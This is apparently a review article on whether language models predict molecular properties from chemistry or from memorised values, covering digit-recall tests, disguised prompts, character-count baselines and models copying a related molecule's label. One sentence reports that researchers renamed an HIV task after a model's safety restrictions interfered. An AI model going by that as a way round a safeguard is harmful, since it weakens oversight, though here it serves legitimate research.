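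An accurate estimate can also get the second digit right. For a boiling point of 184 °C, the estimate only has to fall in the right ten-degree range, which a chemist might manage without having memorised anything. The third digit requires the exact degree, so the 83.8% in that column is better evidence of recall. Larger models also recalled more boiling points. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the first three digits right for 75% of the boiling points, and GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family, for 7%.

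Boiling points and atomic weights appear as plain text on many web pages, while the benchmark values mostly circulate as separate data files. Busch and colleagues suggest that this difference matters more than a dataset's age, but they can only speculate because the companies have not disclosed the training data.

On the antiviral data, the models had no examples and could not have seen the values, yet the median correlation was 0.37, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini reached about 0.70. The models ranked the compounds better than chance but got the scale badly wrong. So a model can make somewhat useful predictions about new molecules from pretraining alone. That need not involve much chemistry, since larger molecules may simply tend to be more potent in such a collection. The team ran its simple baselines only on the three older datasets.

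### What the digits cannot rule out

The digit test would not detect approximate recall or remembered associations between fragments of molecules and typical values. Busch and colleagues therefore regard general knowledge of chemistry as the best interpretation of their results, but not as a demonstrated mechanism.

The test might also miss a value that the model memorised in different units. Web pages often give solubility in grams per litre, while ESOL gives the logarithm of moles per litre. A model that had memorised that about 1.8 grams of benzene dissolve in a litre of water would have to divide by benzene's molecular weight, 78, and take the logarithm to reach −1.64. If it did this roughly, without writing out the steps, it would get the later digits wrong and the test would miss the memorised value. This is less of a problem for lipophilicity, which chemists nearly always report as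 a logarithm.

In September, the team's next study, *Molecular Déjà Vu* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026), tested 22 models on 12 collections of molecular properties and found much more recall. More than half of the models reproduced published values digit for digit on five of the collections, but this happened only in isolated cases on the other seven. The March result therefore holds for nine models and three datasets, and we can't extend it to molecular benchmarks in general.

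With the same molecules and the same prompt, the September test flagged recall 89% more often at the higher of two reasoning levels than at the lowest. The added reasoning steps may help a model identify the compound and retrieve its value, rather than help it work from the structure and rely less on memory. The March digit test asked for only a number, so it may have understated what those models could recall.

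This also makes the good results of recent reasoning models, such as GPT-6 Astra's from 60 examples, harder to interpret, because part of each score may come from memorised values. When Busch and colleagues suppressed recall, the relative differences between the models' errors shrank, so some of the apparent difference in skill had come from how much each model recalled. They conclude that how well a model predicts depends on more than memorised values.

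### One molecule at six levels of blinding

The digit test covers only the answers. In the other half of the March study, Busch and colleagues changed the questions. They defined six levels of blinding, which combine three methods: giving the property a vaguer name, rescaling values and substituting characters.

Take toluene, `Cc1ccccc1`, which one of the study's sample prompts lists with a log solubility of −1.98. To disguise the value *y*, the team reversed its sign and stretched the results to run from 0 to 100:

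*y*′ = 100 × (*y*max − *y*) / (*y*max − *y*min).

If the solubilities in the data ran from −11 to 1, toluene's new value would be 100 × 2.98 / 12 = 24.8. The least soluble compound would get 100 and the most soluble 0. The team disguised the string by replacing each symbol with the same substitute every time. If `C` became `A`, `c` became `a` and `1` became `r`, toluene would become `Aaraaaaar`.

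| Level | The property is called | Toluene appears as | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | log solubility | `Cc1ccccc1` | −1.98 |
| 2 | a property related to solubility | `Cc1ccccc1` | 24.8 |
| 3 | a molecular property | `Cc1ccccc1` | −1.98 |
| 4 | a molecular property | `Cc1ccccc1` | 24.8 |
| 5 | a sample property | `Aaraaaaar` | −1.98 |
| 6 | a sample property | `Aaraaaaar` | 24.8 |

The rest of the prompt also changed between levels. At levels 1 to 4, it described the model as a professional chemist and asked about functional groups. At levels 5 and 6, it described the model as a machine learning model with expertise in regression and asked about "structural features". The sample prompts also include the molecules' ordinary names only at levels 1 to 4. The step from level 4 to level 5 therefore removes the names, the familiar notation and every mention of chemistry at once, so it is impossible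 to tell from the scores which of these mattered.

The substitution preserves everything the string encodes. The two `r`s still mark the ends of a ring, and a branch still opens and closes with the same two symbols. A model could in principle learn this new notation from 1,000 examples, but its earlier training would not have taught it that `a` stands for carbon, or that `B`, which stands for oxygen, usually indicates a more soluble compound.

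### Can a model see through the disguise?

To check whether their disguise worked, Busch and colleagues tested it on boiling points, which they knew the models had memorised. They gave 30 compounds as examples and asked about the others. At level 1, 87% of the answers with the right first digit also had the right second digit. At level 3, which hides the name of the property, the figure was still 83%. A model that sees water paired with 100 and ethanol with 78 can tell that the numbers are boiling points.

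Rescaling the values worked better, but mainly on the weaker models. The share fell to 52% at level 2 and 27% at level 4, where chance is about 10%. For GPT-5 mini it was zero at level 2, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash it was 79% at level 2 and 56% at level 4. Gemini had evidently recalled the published boiling points and worked out the new scale from the examples.

A model needs only two memorized values to work out the conversion. Suppose it has memorized solubilities of −1.98 for toluene and −4.98 for another compound, and the prompt lists them as 24.8 and 49.8. A drop of three units in solubility then corresponds to a rise of 25 points, so the model can convert any other solubility it has memorized to the prompt's scale.

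With the models of 2025, only substituting characters brought the figure close to chance, at 18% for level 5 and 13% for level 6. In the September study, Busch and colleagues found that the strongest models sometimes still recognised molecules from transformed strings when the original values were left in place. A model can treat such strings as a simple cipher and use familiar values to decode them. A transformation that kept one generation of models from recalling memorised values may not work on the next.

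Because the models could undo the rescaling, the March study also included a transformation that is harder to undo. The team ran the solubilities through a sine wave with two full periods:

*y*″ = 50 × (sin(4π*u*) + 1), where *u* = (*y* − *y*min) / (*y*max − *y*min).

With the same range of −11 to 1, toluene and a compound a million times less soluble, with a log solubility of −7.98, now both get 49. More soluble compounds no longer get consistently higher or lower values, and the correlation between the new values and the real solubilities is only about −0.19.

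After the sine transformation, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still reached correlations between 0.63 and 0.75 with 1,000 examples. A conventional method that averages the values of the most similar known molecules fell from 0.81 to 0.49. Busch and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned from the examples, because remembering the true solubility would be almost useless for predicting the transformed values.

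That last inference is too strong for levels 2 and 4, because the new value still follows exactly from the old one despite the low correlation. A model that had memorized the solubilities of many of the examples could infer that values near −2 correspond to about 49, and use this for a new compound. The result is more convincing at level 6, where the disguised strings make it much harder to recall a solubility. The three models scored between 0.63 and 0.70 there, so they must have found a good deal of structure in strings whose symbols had no prior meaning for them.

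The result is also more favourable to language models than the one Joe and colleagues reported. But the two studies do not directly contradict each other, because the nearest-neighbour method is a fairly weak baseline and solubility differs from molecular weight in many ways.

### What Gemini 2.5 Pro lost

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model overall. The table gives its correlations after 1,000 examples, followed by those of two conventional methods that used the same 1,000 molecules. The nearest-neighbour figures are for the method's best setting on each dataset.

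| Condition or method | Solubility | Lipophilicity | Atomisation energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, everything shown | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Level 2 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Level 3 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Level 4 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Level 5 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Level 6, everything disguised | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Formula on character counts | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.67 |

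Each test used only 150 molecules and two runs, so small differences mean little. For lipophilicity, the 95% interval is 0.62 to 0.81 at level 1 and 0.22 to 0.48 at level 6. These intervals do not overlap, but those of most neighbouring levels do.

The disguises made almost no difference for solubility. The correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.93 (0.92 elsewhere in the paper), even though the model was no longer told that it was dealing with molecules. For lipophilicity, the correlation fell by about half, from 0.72 to 0.35. Eight of the nine models lost accuracy on lipophilicity between levels 1 and 6, and the average correlation across all nine fell by 0.175.

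For solubility, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.89 from pretraining alone, with no examples, 0.93 from disguised examples alone, and 0.96 with both. Either source alone worked almost as well as both together. For lipophilicity, the corresponding scores were 0.47, 0.35 and 0.72. Each source was weak alone, and the much higher score with both is the best evidence in the study that knowledge from pretraining can help a model learn from new examples.

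It is harder to say what kind of knowledge this was. The digit test found no sign that the models had memorised the lipophilicity table. But rescaling the values lowered the correlation from 0.72 to 0.57, and a new scale should not have much affected a model that relied only on general relationships. The model may have recalled some values approximately. It may also have learned which lipophilicity values are normal for a drug-like molecule, which it could not apply to numbers from 0 to 100.

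Rescaling tended to help with atomisation energies, perhaps because the original values are large negative numbers, mostly between −500 and −2,500. Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation rose from 0.06 with everything shown to 0.44 with everything disguised. Without examples, the models tended to give energies of the wrong size and sometimes the wrong sign. Busch and colleagues think that Flash's prior expectations about atomisation energy were wrong, and that hiding the property's name let the model use the examples instead.

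Across the nine models and three datasets, hiding the property's name made no reliable difference. Level 1 and level 3 each did better about half of the time. This fits the boiling-point test, where the models could identify the property from its values. But the combined change at level 5 lowered the correlation in 21 of 27 cases, by 8.6 points on average.

### A formula that counts characters

The solubility result looks impressive until one compares it with the formula in the table. The formula counts how often each character occurs in a SMILES string and multiplies each count by a fixed weight:

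predicted value = *w*₀ + *w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + …

For toluene, the counts are one `C`, six `c` and two `1`. Ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large weights, fits the weights to the 1,000 known molecules.

Substituting the characters would not change the formula's results, because it would count `a` where it had counted `c`. It is therefore a fair baseline for a fully blinded language model.

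None of the language models clearly beat the formula when everything was disguised. On solubility, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.93 against the formula's 0.89, but 150 molecules are too few to make much of that difference. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 scored lower than the formula, at 0.86 and 0.82. Gemini was slightly behind the formula on lipophilicity and far behind on atomisation energy.

An early version of the paper proposed that a score which survives blinding indicates "robust reasoning", while one that collapses indicates contamination or shallow rules of thumb. The solubility score survived blinding, but the formula, which involves no reasoning, did nearly as well, so a model can predict solubility from shallow patterns. A collapse is also doubtful evidence of contamination or shallow rules. A chemist given lipophilicity data in an unknown alphabet would do badly too, because they couldn't tell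 which symbol was oxygen.

Su and colleagues make the same objection, and note that the September study concedes that substituting characters makes the task itself harder. A lower score can therefore mean that the model lost access to remembered values, general chemical knowledge, or a familiar notation.

A lead over the formula when nothing is hidden is more informative than a good score under blinding. With full information, Gemini 2.5 Pro led the formula on lipophilicity (0.72 against 0.40) and, by a smaller margin, on solubility (0.96 against 0.89). Character counts cannot explain these leads. On atomisation energy, Gemini scored 0.68 with full information, against the formula's 0.90. This energy is nearly a sum of atomic contributions, much like molecular weight, so the model failed to use an easy rule that was available to it.

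The prompt may have caused this. It told the models to find similar molecules among the examples and calculate a weighted average of their values, which is the nearest-neighbour method. That method scored 0.67 on atomisation energy, almost the same as Gemini. A model following these instructions has no reason to fit a formula, and might have done better if the prompt had left the method open.

### Why sixty examples can be worse than none

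The correlation was lower with 60 solved examples than with none in 19 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. Across all 27, it fell by an average of 3.9 points. If examples made no systematic difference, the correlation would fall in 19 or more combinations about 2.6% of the time. The models did better with 1,000 examples than with 60 in 21 of the 27 combinations, by an average of 11.4 points.

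Busch and colleagues explain this as a conflict between a model's prior knowledge and the examples it is given. Sixty molecules are enough to disrupt that knowledge but too few to replace it, while 1,000 can replace it. This would also explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on atomisation energies when their identity was hidden.

A simpler explanation may be that the prompts without examples asked for a number directly, while the prompts with examples asked for an average over similar molecules. The 60 random compounds may include none very similar to the one in question, and the average will then be poor even if the model could estimate the value better directly. Busch and colleagues noticed a related effect with the boiling points. The models repeated exact values less often when the prompt required an average, because a model that follows that instruction cannot just output a memorized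 number. The runs without examples also used a different and larger set of test molecules. A cleaner comparison would ask for a direct answer in both cases.

In eight of nine cases, the largest model in each family did better with 1,000 examples than with none. But the improvement across all nine models was not statistically significant, and seven of them did worse on lipophilicity when given the examples.

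### What this means for GPT-3's fine-tuning results

The character-count formula makes some of Jablonka and colleagues' success in predicting solubility and lipophilicity much less surprising. A method with no chemical knowledge can predict a property like solubility well from a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning could have taught GPT-3 to weigh characters in a similar way, in which case its good scores would not be evidence that it had learned chemistry from the text it had read.

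Success with very few examples also doesn't show that a model had already learned something relevant, at least for solubility. The relationship is simple enough that a formula that counts the atoms of each element reached a correlation of 0.84 after only 60 molecules, and the one based on characters reached 0.78.

These results don't prove that GPT-3 worked by counting characters. The nine models in the March study were much newer and larger than ada, and they learned from examples in the prompt rather than by fine-tuning. The study also did not cover photoswitches, alloys or orbital energies, where counting characters may do much worse. Xie and colleagues found that fine-tuned GPT-3 was sensitive to the order of characters in a SMILES string, which is hard to explain if the model only counted them.

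The digit test would be of little use for most of the GPT-3 experiments, because the answers were class numbers such as 0 or 1, which have no later digits to check. Blinding is more promising. Jablonka and colleagues tried an early, partial form of it in their test with number codes, but they had no measure of how well simple counting would have done on the same photoswitches.

The same experiment would be much more informative if it tested a property that character counts predict badly, such as lipophilicity, and compared GPT-3 with a formula based on those counts and fitted to the same training molecules. If GPT-3 clearly beat the formula when fine-tuned on ordinary strings but not when fine-tuned on disguised ones, the familiar notation must have given it access to something from pretraining. To find out whether that was chemical knowledge or only practice with the notation, researchers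 would have to keep the notation and change the molecules.

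## Editing molecules and swapping labels

In October 2026, Su and colleagues published a test that changes the molecules but keeps the notation. They give the model a known molecule and describe in words how to turn it into a similar one, which the model must judge without being shown it. Because every symbol keeps its ordinary meaning, the test avoids the main fault of character substitution. They can also give the model the known molecule's measured property, or a false value for it, and see whether the prediction changes.

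### A known molecule plus an edit

One edit in the BACE task replaces a fluorine atom with hydrogen. BACE inhibitors are fairly large, so this example uses the much smaller `NCc1ccc(F)cc1` as a stand-in. The prompt contains this string and an instruction to make the replacement. The model has to work out that the result is `NCc1ccccc1` and predict whether that molecule blocks the enzyme. The example assumes that the original molecule blocks the enzyme and the edited one does not.

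| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Target shown | `NCc1ccccc1` |
| Edit only | `NCc1ccc(F)cc1` and the edit |
| True label | The same, with the known molecule labelled active |
| False label | The same, with the known molecule labelled inactive |

The right answer is "inactive" in every row. A model that copies the known molecule's label gets the third row wrong and the fourth row right.

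The two molecules in each BACE or HIV pair had to share most of their substructures and differ at only one site, by a fragment of at most four atoms. Su and colleagues kept every pair whose molecules differed in activity, then drew an equal number whose molecules had the same activity. This gave 136 pairs for BACE and 242 for HIV. Four more tasks covered the smell of edited molecules, the smell of mirror-image molecules, the ingredients needed to make a molecule, and reaction yields. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

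### Rebuilding a molecule and predicting its activity

A model could make a wrong prediction because it had not worked out which molecule the question was about, so Su and colleagues separately asked the models to write the target's SMILES string. On the five single-molecule tasks, the models wrote it correctly in 86% to 100% of cases. The table compares these results with the models' predictions when the prompt showed the target outright.

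| Model | BACE: rebuilt the target | BACE: right activity | HIV: rebuilt the target | HIV: right activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% | 57% | 95% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90% | 51% | 88% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 51% | 99.6% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 51% | 98% | 61% |

With 136 molecules, guessing would score between about 42% and 58% in 95% of cases, so no model did detectably better than guessing on BACE. The models could evidently read such structures, but this did not help them predict which molecules block the enzyme. The result is also evidence that the models had not memorised the BACE labels, which have been free to download for years, because a model that had memorised them would have scored far higher.

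The HIV scores are weak evidence of what the models know about HIV drugs, because the prompt described the wrong task. Claude's safety restrictions interfered with questions about HIV, so Su and colleagues replaced the task's name with a generic description of enzyme inhibition. But *MoleculeNet* (2017) explains that the labels come from a screen that tested whether compounds stop the virus from replicating. A compound can do that without blocking an enzyme.

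A lopsided dataset could explain why two models scored so far below 50%. *Data-Efficient Molecular Generation with Hierarchical Textual Inversion* (2024) reports that 1,443 of the 41,127 molecules in the HIV collection (3.5%) are active. Most of the pairs that agree are therefore probably pairs of inactive molecules. A model that tends to answer "active" when unsure would do much worse than chance on them.

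As the first section described, all four models predicted reaction yields less accurately than a constant guess at the mean. That guess had an advantage because the mean was calculated from measured yields for these reactions, and the models were not given this information. The models may have partly distinguished better recipes from worse ones but put all the yields on the wrong scale. A correlation between predicted and measured yields would have shown whether this was the case.

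### What the labels changed

Su and colleagues compared each model's score on pairs that agree with its score on pairs that disagree, making 24 comparisons across four models and six tasks. When the models received only the structure and the edit, they did significantly better on agreeing pairs in ten comparisons and significantly worse in two. The researchers took the ten better results as a sign that the known molecule influences predictions even without a label.

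The HIV results suggest another possible cause, which is that each model favors one answer. Without labels, Claude was right for 93% of the agreeing pairs and 52% of the others, while GPT-5.5 was right for 20% and 52%. If most agreeing pairs are inactive, a model could produce Claude's pattern by nearly always answering "inactive", or GPT-5.5's by usually answering "active", without comparing the two molecules.

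Adding the true label had a much clearer effect. The models did significantly better on agreeing pairs in 22 of the 24 comparisons. Claude scored 100% on agreeing pairs and 0% on disagreeing pairs in both BACE and HIV, so it gave the known molecule's label for all 378 targets. Its overall accuracy fell from 57% to 50% on BACE and from 73% to 50% on HIV.

The other models copied the known molecule's label less consistently. An answer that matches this label is right on agreeing pairs and wrong on disagreeing pairs, so we can calculate the rate of matching answers from the two scores. For BACE, the table shows this rate and the share of predictions that changed to match when the researchers replaced the true label with a false one.

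| Model | Matches the label, edit only | Matches the label, true label given | Switches to the false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 73% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47% | 61% | 36% |

On HIV, between 20% and 95% of predictions switched, and DeepSeek was again lowest and Claude highest. A switch isn't always an error, because the false label is the right answer whenever the two molecules in a pair have different true labels.

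The effect was just as strong for mirror-image molecules, which can smell different: one form of carvone smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. Adding the known molecule's smell to the prompt raised GPT-5.5's F1 from 0.25 to 0.99 when the two forms smelled alike and lowered it from 0.19 to 0.06 when they did not. The researchers had selected only pairs with nearly identical or completely different descriptions, so a copied answer would be either almost entirely right or entirely wrong. When the edit changed the molecule's atoms or bonds instead, the label made almost no difference to GPT-5.5's scores, so the models did not copy every label they saw.

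The task about ingredients shows a better use of the known molecule. A pair "agreed" if the two sets of ingredients were similar, but the answer had to match the target's own ingredients exactly. GPT-5.5 was right for 86% of the 28 agreeing pairs when it had the known molecule's ingredients and 36% when it did not. Copying those ingredients unchanged would nearly always have been wrong, because they make a different product. The model must have applied the edit to the ingredients too, as a chemist would when reasoning from a similar reaction. It got none of the 14 disagreeing pairs right. So this task's four comparisons among the 22 are not evidence of simple copying.

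Most of the models predicted yields more accurately when the prompt included the known result. Gemini's average error fell from 34 percentage points to 18, and three of the four models did better than the constant guess. When the prompt included a false yield instead, 61% to 98% of predictions moved toward the false value, and the same three models became less accurate again.

### When copying is a good rule

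Chemists also predict a molecule's properties from its close relatives, because similar molecules usually behave alike. In *MolReJev*, Lu, Li and Bian (2026) gave Qwen3-4B the labels of the four most similar known molecules, and its AUROC rose from 0.42 to 0.60 on BACE and from 0.48 to 0.78 on HIV. They also trained a version of the model to use such examples. It usually did better than a method that only combines the four labels, so it must have used something beyond the labels, such as how the molecules differ.

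Copying would work far better on ordinary HIV data than on Su and colleagues' pairs. With 3.5% of molecules active, two molecules picked at random have the same label in about 0.965² + 0.035² = 93% of cases. In the test, copying was right in exactly 50% of cases, because the researchers kept every pair they could find with different labels and an equal number with matching labels. Nobody told the models about this mix, which made a generally good rule score badly.

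The models also had no way to detect that a label was false. A chemist given a false measurement for a closely related molecule would also, and rightly, change the prediction. The switching therefore shows that the models used the label as evidence, which is not a fault in itself, though they may have given it too much weight.

Copying was most useful in another experiment by Su and colleagues. They asked five models which of five smell receptors a molecule activates, with and without scores from a specialised program. Without the program's scores, DeepSeek, Gemma 4 and two Qwen models scored between 14% and 44%. With them, all four scored exactly 55.9%, as we would expect if each repeated the program's first choice. Gemini scored only 45.5% with the program's scores, perhaps because it sometimes chose a different receptor.

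The pairs that disagree are also hard for methods built for chemistry. Chemists call two similar molecules with very different potency an activity cliff. Changing a single atom can alter how strongly a drug binds by a factor of a thousand, according to *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?* In a milder example from Lu and colleagues, two compounds tested on the enzyme PLK3 differ by one fluorine, and only the one with the extra fluorine is active.

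van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, tested 24 methods on data for 30 proteins. All of them struggled with such molecules, and the neural networks did worse than simpler methods. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Molecular Similarity Works*, found the same kind of weakness in models that predict orbital energies, whose errors were at least 15% higher where similar molecules had very different values.

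Cuccarese (2026), in *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry*, used 25 million pairs of molecules to test what a program can predict from structure alone. The model's first choice of where on a molecule a small change would matter most was right 53% of the time, compared with 27% for guessing. But it could hardly predict which kind of change would matter. The correlation between its predicted rankings and the actual ones was 0.27, compared with 0.20 for a model trained on shuffled data. On unfamiliar molecules the correlation was −0.31, which means the predicted rankings tended to run opposite to the actual ones.

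This makes the BACE scores much less damning. Su and colleagues did not run a conventional method on the same pairs, so we don't know what scores were achievable. Some of the disagreements may also be slight, because two molecules of nearly equal strength can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off between active and inactive.

Even if copying is a good rule, Claude's scores of 100% and 0% remain a problem because in 378 cases it never predicted that an edit would change a molecule's activity. Once it had a label, whatever it knew about the effect of removing a fluorine made no difference to its answers. The usefulness of copying also doesn't easily explain why the models differed. DeepSeek had the same prompts and copied much less, yet it had the highest overall accuracy of the four on BACE with true labels, at 60%, although that lead is small for 136 molecules.

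The test therefore shows only that when a prompt contains the label of a close relative, a good prediction may not depend on the structural difference between the two molecules. This matters for any experiment that supplies solved examples, including those in which general-purpose models outperformed chemical ones. The models may still know some structure-property relationships. Whether a molecule blocks BACE depends on how it fits into a pocket of the protein, which the SMILES string doesn't describe. A fairer test of general chemical knowledge would use the same design with solubility, because a chemist can often predict whether an edit will raise or lower it.

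### Copying without a chemical reason

Galactica, a model from Meta, shows a cruder form of copying. Meta trained it on scientific papers and databases, including molecules and their properties from PubChem, so it is not a general-purpose model. Zhao, Edwards and Ji tested the 1.3-billion-weight version in *What a Scientific Language Model Knows and Doesn't Know about Chemistry* (2023). For each property, they gave it five randomly chosen molecules with their values and asked for the value of a sixth, and they did this 100 times.

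About 60% of its answers were exact copies of one of the five values. Two different molecules rarely have exactly the same density or melting point, so coincidence can't explain this. In 41% of all cases, the model repeated the value of the last example. Copying from a closely related molecule, as Claude did, makes some chemical sense, but an example's position in the prompt has nothing to do with chemistry.

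Galactica was slightly more likely to copy answers from examples with similar molecules. When the five examples are ranked from the most to the least similar string, the copied example had an average rank of 2.68, compared with 3 for random copying. For four of the eight properties that Zhao and colleagues could check, the copied answers were, on average, no further from the truth than its other answers.

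Molecular weight is the most revealing case, because a model can calculate it from the string. Galactica copied 82% of its answers, and its typical error on random compounds rose from 96 without examples to 126 with them. When the researchers replaced the example values with random numbers, the error rose to 244. A model that only copied would also do worse with random values, because a real molecule's weight is usually a better guess than a random number between 0 and 1,000. The increase therefore doesn't show that Galactica had learned anything from the true values.

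Models also follow labels in other subjects, and larger models do so more. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed all the labels in a prompt's examples but scored the answers against the true labels. Large models followed the reversed labels so closely that they scored well below random guessing. GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing, and small models largely kept to their original answers. A newer, larger model may therefore be more likely than an older one to follow a label in the prompt that contradicts what it learned in pretraining.

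### Predicting a property from the authors' names

A model can also take a shortcut when the prompt contains no label to copy. In *Clever Materials*, Jablonka looked for such shortcuts by predicting materials' properties using only guesses about who had published each material, where and when.

One of the study's five tasks was to pick out the most heat-resistant tenth of a set of metal-organic frameworks. The guessed authors, journals and years gave an accuracy of 0.901, against 0.923 for a conventional model. As with the solar-cell materials, always answering "no" would give about 0.90, so the guessed details added almost nothing by this measure. Jablonka's baseline is easier to beat because it guesses at random in the right proportions, and should score about 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Jablonka warns that the size of the effect depends on the choice of score. Better evidence comes from predicting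 whether a framework survives the removal of its solvent. The guessed details gave an accuracy of 0.655 on that task, above the baseline but below the conventional model.

Blevins and Quigley (2025) had already tried the idea on drug-like molecules in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language. They trained a program to guess which of 1,815 prolific authors had published a molecule. One of its first five guesses was right 60% of the time, even for molecules with unfamiliar core structures. A second program used only these guesses and a protein's identity to predict whether the molecule was active against that protein. Its AUROC was 0.652, compared with 0.656 for a program that received the molecule's fingerprint instead of the guesses.

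Laboratories tend to work on particular proteins and make particular kinds of molecule. A program that recognises a laboratory's style can therefore guess which protein a molecule was meant for. Since chemists mostly publish molecules that work reasonably well, the program can also guess that the molecule binds to that protein, without modelling why.

In both studies, however, the program guessed the authors from the chemistry, so the guesses still contain chemical information. Blevins and Quigley confirmed this by reconstructing much of a molecule's fingerprint from its list of author probabilities. A high score may therefore mean that the second program recovered the structure and used it in the ordinary way. The studies show that the data cannot distinguish a chemical explanation from a social one, but they do not show that conventional models rely on the authors.

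A benchmark score shows that something in the input correlates with the answer in one collection of data, but not whether the correlation would hold for a laboratory with different habits. A language model has even more opportunity to use such correlations, because its training text may include the papers themselves. It could associate a SMILES string with a series of compounds that a drug company described as potent, even if the value for that particular molecule never appeared in its training text.

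Researchers can test for this by excluding all the work of some laboratories, or everything published after a certain year, from the training examples. They can also report how a program scores when given only the source of each molecule. Both studies recommend such checks. The shuffled labels that Jablonka's team used with GPT-3 would not have revealed such a shortcut, because shuffling also breaks the connection between a laboratory and its results.
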